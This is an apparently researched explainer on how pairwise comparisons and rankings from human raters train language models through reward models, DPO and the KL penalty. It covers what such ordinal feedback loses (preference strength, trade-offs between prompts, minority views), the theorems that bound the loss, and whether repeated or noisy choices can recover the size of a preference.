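# Preference strength, competing objectives and minority views in pairwise and ranked human feedback

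## How comparisons and rankings become a training signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large collection of documents, and RLHF then shapes how it responds to a user. Raters compare two or more responses to the same prompt, and training makes responses like the ones they prefer more likely. The judgement is usually a *pairwise comparison*, which records only that one response is better than another. Sometimes it is a *ranking*, which puts three or more responses in order without recording how far apart they are in quality.

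Before the method was used for chatbots, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) applied it to simulated robots and Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to summaries of Reddit posts. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

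### One comparison, from the click to the trained model

Suppose a user asks what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit, and the model produces two responses. Response A gives the correct legal deadline in three sentences. Response B is warmer and fuller but gets the deadline wrong. A rater reads both and clicks A. The database then stores the prompt, both responses and the rater's choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed ties, which they stored as a label split equally between the two options, and discarded pairs that the rater could not compare.

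Developers use these records to fit a *reward model*, a network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single score. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual practice, it is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that produces the score. Fitting it requires some assumption about how the quality of responses turns into clicks. The common choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each response a *utility* u, a number for how good the response is to a person, and sets the chance of choosing response x over response y at

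P(x over y) = σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. The choice sharpness β sets how reliably the rater picks the better response. With a utility gap of 1, the rater picks it 73% of the time when β = 1 and 95% of the time when β = 3. As β approaches zero, the probability approaches 50%. Only the difference in utility matters, so adding 10 to both utilities doesn't change the probability.

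Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that leads to this formula. Every response has one true utility, the same for everybody, and each rater perceives it with a personal bias. The difference between a rater's biases on two responses follows a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, raters disagree because they misperceive the same true utility. That is a strong assumption for a question like the landlord one, where some people may value warmth more than others.

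The reward model's scores r should make the recorded clicks probable. For a chosen response w and a rejected response l, the loss is

−log σ(r(w) − r(l)),

averaged over the dataset. No β appears because the scores absorb it: if the Bradley-Terry model holds, r estimates β times the utility, plus a constant that can differ from prompt to prompt. Say the reward model starts by scoring A at 0.2 and B at 0.5. It then gives the rater's actual click a probability of 43%, and the loss is 0.85. Training pushes A's score up and B's down. At 0.9 and 0.1 the probability is 69% and the loss 0.37.

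A wider gap always lowers the loss on that single record, so the record alone does not limit the gap. The limits come from the rest of the data, especially pairs of similar responses where the choice went the other way, and from any constraints the developers put on the network. Repeated judgements of the same pair are rare. Sun and colleagues point out that a typical dataset compares each response only once, whereas 130 models on a public chatbot-ranking site had averaged over 26,000 matches each. The reward model therefore has to estimate how far A is ahead of B largely from other prompts and responses.

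In the last step, developers train the language model to score well. Write π for the probabilities that the model under training assigns to responses, and π₀ for those of the model it started from. For each prompt, training maximises

E[r(x)] − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the model's responses. The second is the *KL penalty*: the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over responses drawn from π, multiplied by a coefficient λ. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only on text resembling what it was fitted to, and without a penalty the language model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer. (Many papers write β for this coefficient, which has nothing to do with choice sharpness.)

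In the best solution, π(x) is proportional to π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/λ). If the starting model was equally likely to produce A and B and their scores differ by 0.8, the trained model produces A about five times as often as B with λ = 0.5, and about 3,000 times as often with λ = 0.1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) therefore warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors which look minor in the reward model can become large in the trained one. The size of the score gap strongly affects the trained model, although the rater indicated only which response they preferred.

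Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses the same labels without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same Bradley-Terry form and raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with both probabilities measured relative to the starting model's.

### Rankings

A rater who has read a prompt and two responses can read a few more responses with little extra effort. Ouyang and colleagues showed their raters between four and nine responses at a time to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of k responses contains k(k−1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. However, pairs from the same ranking are highly correlated. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They got better results by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

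The other route fits the ranking whole, with the Plackett-Luce model. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the rater picks the best response from the full set, then the best of those left, and so on:

P(x₁ over x₂ over … over xₖ) = the product, for i from 1 to k−1, of exp(βu(xᵢ)) / [exp(βu(xᵢ)) + … + exp(βu(xₖ))].

For three responses with utilities 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the first choice has probability 0.67 and the second 0.73, so the full ranking has probability 0.49. With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, as *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) notes. In both cases, the feedback doesn't record how much better one response is than another. One rater may find the second response nearly as good as the first and the third useless, while another thinks only the first is any good, and both submit the same ranking.

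### Why developers ask for an order instead of a number

Comparisons and rankings are *ordinal data*, which record only order. *Cardinal data* also record the size of differences, so a gap of 5 represents a difference five times as large as a gap of 1. Developers had reasons not to rely on marks out of ten, although these seem an easy way to collect cardinal data.

Researchers collect comparisons partly because they can be quick and consistent. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, raters took three to five seconds to compare two video clips of robots or games, each one to two seconds long. Comparing two long written answers takes longer. Christiano and colleagues said they used comparisons mainly because people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent absolute scores. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014) reports that, in experiments on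 a variety of tasks, a single score was often considerably noisier than a single comparison. It also notes that converting scores into comparisons can only lose information, so comparisons are better when their lower noise makes up for that loss.

The other reason is that people use numerical scales differently. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, imagine a lenient reviewer who never goes below 0.6 and a strict one who never goes above 0.4. If each reviews a different paper, the lenient reviewer's paper gets the higher score whatever its quality. Subtracting each reviewer's average would correct for this, given enough reviews, but reviewers can also space their scores differently. One reviewer's 0.2 and 0.3 may correspond to another's 0.1 and 0.9. These differences don't affect the order in which a reviewer ranks items, provided that each reviewer gives better items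 higher scores.

Wang and Shah prove that scores contain usable information beyond their order, contrary to what many researchers had concluded. Even when the scales are arbitrary, a suitably randomised rule that uses the scores beats every rule that uses only the order. Their theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum size for the advantage, and they exclude quick microtasks, where people's scores may contradict their own rankings. Much paid rating work probably resembles those microtasks. The practical argument for comparisons therefore holds up fairly well on cost and noise per judgement, but it doesn't show that an order is enough to train on.

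### Where comparisons are still in use

Comparisons are no longer the only source of feedback in post-training. Where a program can check a result, such as a mathematical answer or code that must pass tests, developers can reward the model for passing the check. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says developers use preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which explanation is clearer, which tone is kinder, or which poem is better. He explains in the course's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that preferences are needed because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a response.

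Written rubrics, which list criteria for a good response, serve some of the same purposes as comparisons but do not always replace them. Rafailov and colleagues describe work in which a language model follows a rubric to label pairs of responses, and the pipeline then uses these labels in place of human ones. The Manning edition of Lambert's book describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Automatic checks can also supply comparisons, by pairing a correct solution with an incorrect one.

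Companies rarely publish their data or methods, so it is hard to establish how much of a frontier model's training still relies on comparisons. *Steered Not Stirred* calls Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models "pervasive in LLM post-training", and *TLRS-DPO* (2026) calls DPO the foundation of modern preference alignment methods, though both papers work within this family of methods. Lambert's lecture gives more concrete examples. ChatGPT has shown users two responses side by side. NVIDIA has released human preference datasets under the name HelpSteer. Arena, a company that ranks models by public votes on pairs of responses, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, although its rankings are mainly for evaluation. Some rating screens ask how much better one response is, and early work on Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale. According to Lambert, however, almost everyone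 reduces the judgement to chosen and rejected before training.

### Measuring what an order leaves out

To measure how much is lost by training on order alone, researchers need a standard that the labels do not contain. The usual one is *average utility*, the mean of a response's utility over all the people concerned. It assumes that different people's utilities can be compared, which is open to dispute. *Distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that a method reaches, taken over all the utilities that could have produced the same comparisons. The measure comes from voting theory, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applied it to RLHF and related methods.

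Take ten raters who always choose the response with the higher utility for them, on a scale from 0 to 1:

- Response A is worth 0.5 to six raters and 0 to the other four, an average of 0.3.
- Response B is worth 0.4 to the same six and 0.9 to the other four, an average of 0.6.

A wins by six votes to four. A method that chooses the majority winner achieves half the highest available average utility, so its distortion is at least 2.

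Training a model on raters' choices can lose three kinds of information. Preference strength is lost because a choice produces the same label whether the better response saves the user from missing a legal deadline or is just phrased slightly better. The trade-off between objectives is lost because the label doesn't show whether the rater chose A over B for its accuracy or its brevity. Minority views are lost because developers usually fit one reward model to everyone's comparisons, so the outnumbered raters' choices only reduce the margin by which the majority's preferred response scores higher.

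## Why an order cannot settle trade-offs between large and small improvements

Suppose one rater judges every response, never makes a mistake and never changes their mind. If comparisons still leave out something training needs, noise or disagreement between people can't be the cause. Assume too that the rater's preferences are consistent in the decision theorist's sense, which means they are *complete* (the rater can compare any two responses) and *transitive* (a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry notes that many philosophers don't think rationality requires complete preferences. Assuming completeness favors comparisons, though, because a rater who couldn't judge some pairs would supply less data.

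### What a perfect ranking leaves open

A rater who consistently follows a utility function u picks response x over response y exactly when u(x) > u(y). Replacing u with f(u), where f is any strictly increasing function, leaves every choice unchanged, because f(u(x)) > f(u(y)) in exactly the same cases. Utilities of 1, 2 and 3 produce the same comparisons as 1, 4 and 9, or as 1, 2 and 1,000. Asking about the same pair again adds no information, because this rater always gives the same answer.

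A ranking of k responses has k−1 gaps between neighbours, and the ranking is consistent with any positive sizes for those gaps. A ranking of nine responses, for example, leaves eight gaps of unknown size. Adding a tenth response between the third and fourth splits one gap in two, and the sizes of both parts are still unknown.

Raters also compare only responses to the same prompt, so f can differ from one prompt to the next. They would make the same choices whether every improvement on legal questions mattered a thousand times more than every improvement on birthday messages or a thousand times less.

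Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome. For example, a developer who only wants the best response to one prompt needs only the order. The order is not enough when the developer has to compare mixtures of responses. Suppose the best response is worth 1, the worst 0 and the middle one m. A model that always gives the middle response is better than one that gives the best response half the time and the worst the other half only if m is above 0.5, and a ranking of the three responses doesn't show whether it is. The same problem arises in choosing between models when each does better on some prompts and worse on others.

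### One medical error against two small gains

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example with three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, an improvement worth 100. Model B leaves the error in but has slightly better spelling and style on the other two prompts, an improvement worth 0.2 on each. B wins two of the three comparisons, although A is better overall by 99.6.

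Counting wins picks the wrong model here, but no other method that uses only these three clicks would be reliable either. If the medical error were a harmless slip and correcting it were worth only 0.3, the rater would make the same three choices, but B would be the better model. A is better whenever the correction is worth more than 0.4, and the clicks show only that it is worth more than zero.

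A developer would like both the correction and the better style in one model, but Whitfill and Slocum assume that this isn't always possible. They consider a set of *feasible* models, which the network's weights can represent and which stay close enough to the pretrained model. The KL penalty enforces that closeness, since penalising divergence from the pretrained model has the same effect as capping it.

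They also assume that the rater has consistent preferences over whole models. Besides completeness and transitivity, this requires two technical conditions on how preferences behave when models are mixed at random. The value of a model to the rater is then a sum over all prompts x and responses y:

value of π = Σ π(y|x) · r(x, y),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. The number r(x, y) covers both how good the response is and how much the prompt matters. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two versions of r imply the same preferences between models exactly when r₁(x, y) = a·r₂(x, y) + b(x), with a above zero. The constant b can change from prompt to prompt, but the multiplier a has to be the same for all of them. A developer therefore needs the relative sizes of improvements on different prompts, and comparisons within each prompt don't contain them.

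### The impossibility theorem and its proof

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given a dataset of comparisons, however large, and a set of feasible models can output the most preferred feasible model for every feasible set and every consistent preference.

To prove it, suppose that such an algorithm exists and that only two models are feasible. The models differ on two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to a question about a landlord, and Model 2 writes the better birthday message. Ana and Ben agree on which response is better for every prompt. Ana values the better landlord answer at 5 and the better birthday message at 1, so she prefers Model 1. Ben values them at 1 and 5, so he prefers Model 2.

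Ana and Ben would click identically on every pair, so their datasets are the same, and the algorithm must produce the same output for both. If it outputs Model 1, it fails Ben, and if it outputs Model 2, it fails Ana. This contradicts the assumption that it always succeeds. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the algorithm would still have some chance of outputting the wrong model for at least one of them.

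Ana and Ben are two people who could each have produced the same dataset, not two raters who disagree within one. Whitfill and Slocum usually think of the preference in question as the developer's own. The theorem covers RLHF and DPO. It also covers DPO variants that give more weight to stronger preferences, if those variants take the strength from a reward model fitted to comparisons.

The theorem doesn't establish how often an algorithm picks the wrong model or how much worse that model is. If most improvements in a dataset are about equally valuable, counting wins will usually identify the better model. The proof also depends on raters judging one prompt at a time. If someone asked Ana which of the two models she preferred as a whole, her single ordinal judgement would settle the matter. For real chatbots, however, Whitfill and Slocum suggest that a rater might need weeks to make that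 judgement about GPT-4o and Grok 3.

Whitfill and Slocum also looked for such trade-offs in a DPO run by tracking the loss on 100 validation prompts. The average loss fell, but 27% of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. DPO's loss starts at log 2, about 0.69, on every pair because the model hasn't yet moved from its starting point. A higher loss means that training has shifted probability towards the rejected response, relative to the chosen one. They conclude that DPO is trading some prompts off against others with no data on how to do so. That is plausible, but the model may have generalised badly to those pairs, or some labels may have been wrong. The experiment doesn't show that doing better on the 27 prompts would have made the model do worse on any of the other 73.

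### Prompts as voters, capabilities as candidates

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, work out how large the loss can get. They describe a pretrained model as a set of capabilities, or "circuits", such as answering directly or checking each step. They assume that post-training only changes which capabilities the model uses for which prompts, without creating new ones. This is a simplification, but they cite some support for it, including findings that base models already show reasoning behaviours and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

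The model sorts prompts into a limited number of internal categories and picks a capability, or a random mix of capabilities, for each category. Zhao and colleagues compare this to an election in which the prompts are voters and the capabilities are candidates. A prompt's ballot is the rater's ranking of the responses that the different capabilities would give to it. Every prompt in a category gets the same capability or mix, so the categories are like electoral districts, and post-training also resembles drawing their boundaries.

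Their simplest example has three prompts, three capabilities and a model that can't tell the prompts apart, so it has to use one capability for all of them. These utilities fit the example:

| | Capability A | Capability B | Capability C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Comparisons won, out of 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |

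Zhao and colleagues rely on an earlier result that standard RLHF favours the option with the highest *Borda score*, which is the share of comparisons an option wins. Here A has the highest Borda score, but C has the highest total utility. C never gives the best response but comes close on all three prompts, so they call it a "compromise candidate". If C were worth 0.1 on each prompt instead of 0.9, every ranking would stay the same, but C's total utility would drop to 0.3 and A would be the right choice.

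### How large the loss can get

Zhao and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond RLHF to any post-training algorithm and any pretrained model, even with unlimited noiseless comparisons. There is always some utility function for which the trained model falls short of the best available one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of capabilities. The theorem assumes that prompts far outnumber both capabilities and internal categories. It holds even when the utilities of all capabilities add up to 1 on every prompt, which stops a few high-stakes prompts from dominating the average.

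A small version of the proof uses 100 capabilities and a model that can't tell its prompts apart:

1. Split the prompts into ten equal groups. For group 1 the rater ranks the response from capability 1 first, for group 2 the response from capability 2, and so on up to group 10. The other capabilities follow in a fixed order.
2. The algorithm receives these rankings and decides how often the model uses each capability. It can't use all ten favourites more than 10% of the time, so at least one of them, say capability 7, gets 10% or less.
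3. Now choose the utilities. For prompts in group 7, capability 7 is worth about 1 and every other capability about 0. For all other prompts, every capability is worth about 0.01. Tiny differences keep the rankings as they were.
4. The trained model has an average utility of at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used capability 7 would average about 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, nearly six times as much.

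Choosing the utilities after seeing the algorithm's output is fair because the algorithm received only the rankings, and these utilities fit them. If the algorithm had neglected capability 3 instead, different utilities that fit the same rankings would have made capability 3 the important one.

Zhao and colleagues also consider a model that can tell some prompts apart. They assign the prompts to groups at random and show that at least one such assignment leaves a nearly even mix of groups in the model's categories, however the model learns to sort the prompts. The argument above then applies within each category.

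*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) stated that comparisons can leave the best way of responding undetermined if they are noise-free, or if they are noisy and the effect of utility on the chance of each choice is unknown. Zhao and colleagues later extended the noise-free result to every pretrained model and added a lower bound on the utility that training can lose.

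Zhao and colleagues also prove a version with noisy choices. Noise could in principle show how large an improvement is, if raters waver more when two responses are close. In this version the rater chooses x over y with probability u(x)/(u(x) + u(y)), a form of the Bradley-Terry model with linear scores. Utilities of 0.9 and 0.1 then give a 90% chance of choosing x, and so do utilities of 0.009 and 0.001. With unlimited data, an algorithm could learn the ratio between two utilities on a prompt, but not how large they are compared with utilities on other prompts. The bound now grows in proportion to the number of capabilities, apart from logarithmic factors. It is larger than the noise-free bound, even though the algorithm has more information, because the utilities on each prompt no longer have to add up to 1. The theorem doesn't apply to the logistic formula that developers normally use,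 which depends on differences in utility instead of ratios.

### Does this suppress backtracking?

Zhao and colleagues think an important real example of the compromise candidate is *backtracking*, where a model stops partway through a problem to recheck and rework an earlier step. Backtracking makes an answer longer and messier. It doesn't help on easy problems, but it can correct an otherwise wrong answer on hard ones.

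Suppose a direct style solves eight of ten problems and a backtracking style solves all ten. A correct direct answer is worth 1, a correct answer with backtracking 0.9 and a wrong answer 0. The direct style wins eight of the ten comparisons but averages 0.8, against 0.9 for backtracking. A model that could predict which two problems were hard could backtrack only on those. Otherwise it needs a general policy, and comparisons favour the direct style even though its average is lower.

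Some of the evidence supports the idea that models can't backtrack selectively. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro classify the backtracking in answers by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to ten problems, and the vast majority of it corrected no error. They also corrupted models' reasoning as the models wrote it. When they inserted "not" every 100 tokens (words or parts of words), an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 40% to 28%, while a version of it trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning stayed at 56%. Other corruptions did lower the reasoning model's accuracy, but proportionally less than the ordinary model's. This fits their view that reasoning models learn a generally cautious strategy, although 25 problems is a small test.

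In their main experiment, Zhao and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate many answers to maths and reasoning questions. For each question, they paired the shortest correct answer that didn't backtrack with the longest correct answer that did. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the rater, with either the labelling instructions that Ouyang and colleagues had used or a short request to pick the better response. It chose the answer without backtracking in 52% to 94% of pairs, depending on the questions and instructions. When the pairs instead used the shortest answer of each kind, the range was 56% to 78%, so length explains only part of the preference.

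In these results, an AI rater prefers responses without backtracking when backtracking makes no difference to the answer. Every pair contained two correct answers, so the results don't show that backtracking loses overall. They leave out the cases where backtracking is useful. A human rater who noticed that the direct answer was wrong would presumably prefer the response that backtracked. Zhao and colleagues also didn't train a model on such comparisons to see whether it backtracked less. The effect would depend on raters seeing the reasoning, since a developer could show them only the final answer.

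The argument matters most where no program can check the answer, as in planning a trip or writing a research report, because success in these tasks comes in many degrees, which people have to judge. Raters could also follow an instruction to reward backtracking, but someone would have to know beforehand to look for that strategy.

### When an order is enough

The square-root bound describes a rather artificial worst case. The proof assigns prompts to groups at random, so two nearly identical questions about the same medicine can need completely different capabilities. Real prompts have more structure. Questions about medicines tend to resemble each other in wording and in what a good answer requires, and a model can learn to handle them differently from requests for birthday messages. The theorem doesn't give the loss for typical prompts, and Zhao and colleagues don't measure it.

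Their full bound also shrinks as the model gets better at telling prompts apart. Apart from a constant factor, it is the smaller of √|S| and

|Q| / (√(|Q| · (log|Φ| + |Z|)) + |Z|),

where |S| is the number of capabilities, |Q| the number of prompts, |Z| the number of internal categories and |Φ| the number of ways in which the network could sort prompts into them. With a million prompts, 1,000 categories and log|Φ| = 9,000, the second expression is about 10. A model with 10,000 capabilities then has a bound of about 10 instead of 100. With as many categories as prompts, the expression is below 1 and the bound guarantees no loss at all.

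A model that could treat every prompt separately would not have to choose between the medical correction and the better style. It would give the preferred response to each prompt, and the order alone would identify that response. Larger models probably get closer to this, so trade-offs caused by limited capacity should become less common as models improve. Trade-offs will remain where the prompt doesn't reveal which approach will work, as with a maths problem that only turns out to be hard halfway through.

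The KL penalty creates a separate difficulty, even for a model with unlimited capacity, because it makes the size of the score gaps matter. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give the better and the worse response to each prompt, and λ is 0.5. With the true gaps, the trained model gives the correct medical answer practically every time and the better-styled answer about 60% of the time. If the reward model instead scores every improvement as 1, because its data recorded only which response won, both figures are 88%. The model then still makes the dangerous medical error in 12% of answers, and training has shifted it further toward the better style than the true gap justifies.

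Zhao and colleagues suggest telling raters to call a tie unless one response is significantly better, a partial remedy that needs no numbers from them. In the medical example, both style comparisons become ties, so A wins the only comparison that still counts. But all improvements above the threshold still count the same, so an improvement worth 5 would cancel out the correction worth 100. Zhao and colleagues expect this to work only for a narrow set of problems, such as those where success is nearly binary. They are more hopeful about adding a small amount of cardinal data, and *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) likewise cites work in which a few bits of cardinal data per voter improve the worst case in single-winner elections.

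## When choice frequencies reveal preference strength

Whitfill and Slocum's impossibility theorem assumes that raters are perfectly consistent, and the main reply is that real raters are not. Someone who judges the same two responses twice may choose differently the second time, and this should happen more often when the responses are close in quality. If so, how often a rater picks the better response gives some indication of how much better it is.

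People sometimes change their choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They repeated their choice in 17 of the 29 comparisons (59%) where they had first called a response "slightly better", which implies a rate of 74% in the other 46. As expected, they repeated slight preferences less often, but with so few comparisons the difference could be due to chance.

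### From a frequency back to a gap

Solving the Bradley-Terry formula for the utility gap gives

u(x) − u(y) = (1/β) · log(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the chance that the rater picks x over y. The quantity log(p/(1 − p)) is called the *log-odds* of the choice. With β = 1, a 95% chance means a gap of 2.9.

Ana and Ben, who made identical clicks despite their opposite priorities, would now produce different data. If both choose according to this formula with β = 1, Ana picks the better landlord answer, worth 5 to her, 99.3% of the time and the better birthday message, worth 1, 73% of the time. Ben's percentages are reversed. With enough repeats, a developer could tell them apart and choose the right model for each. The developer doesn't need to know β, as long as it is the same for both prompts, because multiplying every gap by the same number leaves preferences between models unchanged.

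Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this for tasks with a series of decisions. With unlimited comparisons, logistic noise reveals how much rewards differ, while noiseless comparisons may reveal only their order. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise. A rater who always knows the better response but hits the wrong button 5% of the time would choose correctly 95% of the time however large the difference in reward, so the choice frequencies wouldn't reveal its size.

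Even when a rater's choices fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, they can't show how much more the rater cares about one response than another, because different sets of scores predict the same choices. Sun and colleagues write the model in two equivalent ways, one with differences between scores and one with ratios between their exponentials. Responses that score 0, 1 and 2 in the first version score 1, 2.7 and 7.4 in the second, and both versions predict exactly the same choices. The two steps between neighbouring responses are equal in the first version, but the upper step is almost three times the lower one in the second.

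### Large gaps leave almost no reversals

Suppose that the logistic formula is correct, utilities run from 0 to 1, and β is 10. The rater then picks the worse response this often:

| Utility gap | Chance of picking the better response | Reversals per 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 269 |
| 0.2 | 88.1% | 119 |
| 0.5 | 99.33% | 6.7 |
| 0.8 | 99.97% | 0.3 |

Once the gap is large, each further increase of 0.1 divides the number of reversals by about 2.7, so the number of repeats needed to see any reversals grows exponentially with the gap.

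If the rater judges each pair a hundred times, the chance of seeing no reversals is about 50% for the 0.5 pair and 97% for the 0.8 pair, so the two records will often be identical. Roughly a thousand judgements of each pair would usually show which gap is larger. Estimating the size of the larger gap takes far more, because the rater reverses the 0.8 pair only about ten times in 30,000 judgements. The gaps are easier to compare when the rater is less reliable. With β = 1, the rater picks the better response 62% of the time in the 0.5 pair and 69% in the 0.8 pair, and a few hundred judgements of each would usually show which gap is larger.

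Near certainty, small errors in a reward model's probabilities also become large errors in its gaps. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, give an example with three responses. In the data, raters pick A over C 99% of the time and B over C 98% of the time. Two reward models both learn the second figure correctly, but one puts the first at 99.99% and the other at 98.01%. With β = 1, these correspond to gaps of 9.2 and 3.9. Asked about A and B, which neither model has seen together, the first predicts that raters will almost always pick A and the second predicts an even split. (The paper gives 96% for the first prediction, although its formula gives 99.5%.)

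### One comparison per pair

Most preference datasets contain a single judgement of each pair, so they have no choice frequencies from which to infer preference strength. Sun and colleagues note that estimating a separate score for each of N responses needs at least on the order of N log N comparisons. For a million responses, that is about 14 million comparisons, ignoring constant factors, while the dataset may contain only half a million.

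Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how a reward model can go wrong when a pair has only one label. In their example, response 1 has a utility of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have a utility of 0. Raters compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times but responses 1 and 3 only once. With β = 1, response 1 has a 73% chance of winning that one comparison. Whichever response wins, nothing else in the data limits the gap between their scores, so training a reward model with a separate score for each response pushes the gap towards infinity. In the 27% of cases where response 3 wins, it ends up with the highest score, and a language model trained without a KL penalty would always give that response.

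Zhu and colleagues propose gradually replacing the labels with the reward model's predicted probabilities during training. Pairs with many comparisons keep their correct score gaps, while those with few have little effect. This prevents runaway scores, but it can't recover how strong the preference was.

### Repeats from similar pairs

A reward model doesn't have a free score for each response, however. It is a network that has to score all responses with the same weights, and Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, argue that this lets it learn some preference strength from single labels. Their argument has three parts:

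1. The Bradley-Terry formula ties the size of a gap to the probability of a choice.
2. The usual loss is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model predicts the true probability.
3. Networks tend to give similar scores to similar inputs, so labels on similar pairs act somewhat like repeated judgements of one pair.

For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 different questions about deposits, each with one correct answer and one that gets the deadline wrong. Raters judge each pair once and pick the correct answer in 950 of them. If the network treats all these pairs alike, it minimizes the loss by giving each one a gap of log(0.95/0.05), or about 2.9. It has then estimated a choice frequency across the 1,000 pairs, even though each pair has only one label.

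The single score per response also lets the network combine evidence from different comparisons. If raters prefer A to C strongly and A to B only slightly, B should be better than C even if nobody has compared them. Sun and colleagues show that a network fitted to such comparisons can approximate the true utilities, up to a constant, as the data grow. Their proof assumes that the noise in raters' judgements has the same logistic distribution for every pair.

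Kaufmann and colleagues also tested how well ordinary Bradley-Terry training recovers preference strength, using artificial data with known utilities. They measured the correlation between the true and estimated sizes of utility gaps, ignoring which response was better. A correlation of 0 means the model learned nothing about size, and 1 means it learned the sizes perfectly, apart from their scale. The standard model scored reliably above 0 in every setting, but lower than a method also trained on simulated response times, so training on choices alone had not recovered all the information about strength.

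They describe the strength learned this way as indirect and possibly weak or noisy, depending on the data, the network and whether the choice formula holds. They add that single yes-or-no labels can still push the gaps between the network's scores towards infinity if nothing smooths those scores. Also, if raters compare poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't fix how a poem's score relates to a program's.

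That last limit does little harm, because only the gaps matter for choosing between models. But gaps for poems and code are comparable only if β is the same for both. If raters judge code more consistently than poems, so that β is twice as large for code, the reward model will assign an improvement in code twice the gap it assigns an equally valuable improvement in a poem.

### Ease of judgement and importance

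Raters probably detect some differences more reliably than others. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs of responses. The responses in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling error in one. In the second pair, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Raters would choose the better response almost every time in both pairs, so the Bradley-Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same value. Repeating the comparisons would only confirm that both choices are easy.

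The estimated gaps can even reverse the order of importance. If raters pick the correctly spelled answer 99% of the time, the estimated gap for the spelling error is 4.6 with β = 1. If the medical error is harder to notice and they pick the accurate answer only 80% of the time, its gap is 1.4. Training would then reward correcting the spelling more than three times as much as correcting the medical error.

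Inconsistent judgements don't always mean that a rater finds two things close. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot responses, where one person gave different scores to identical responses to the same prompt. One person gave 87 and 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Another gave 47 and 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt. The paper classifies one case, or 2%, as instability in a genuine preference. It attributes the others to people having no real opinion, people forming one on the spot, or measurement problems. These are scores rather than comparisons, and because the paper looked only at cases where the scores disagreed, the examples don't show how common this is.

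### Close pairs and hidden differences

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, builds a model in which judging takes effort. It draws on the economic theory of rational inattention, where people gather information only as long as it is worth the cost. The log-odds of choosing x over y are

η + β · (u(x) − u(y)),

where both η and β can differ from pair to pair. Here u is the utility that the rater would assign after taking in everything relevant. The multiplier β is attention, which is low when the difference is costly to check. The default η covers habits unrelated to quality, such as choosing the first response shown. Xing presents the formula as a simplified description that the theory motivates, since the theory yields it exactly only under special conditions.

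In this model, a nearly even split can come from a small gap or from low attention. Two birthday messages with a gap of 0.2 and attention of 1 produce a 55% majority for the better one. Two medical answers with a gap of 4 produce the same majority if the error is buried in a plausible paragraph and attention is only 0.05. A standard reward model estimates a gap of 0.2 for both pairs.

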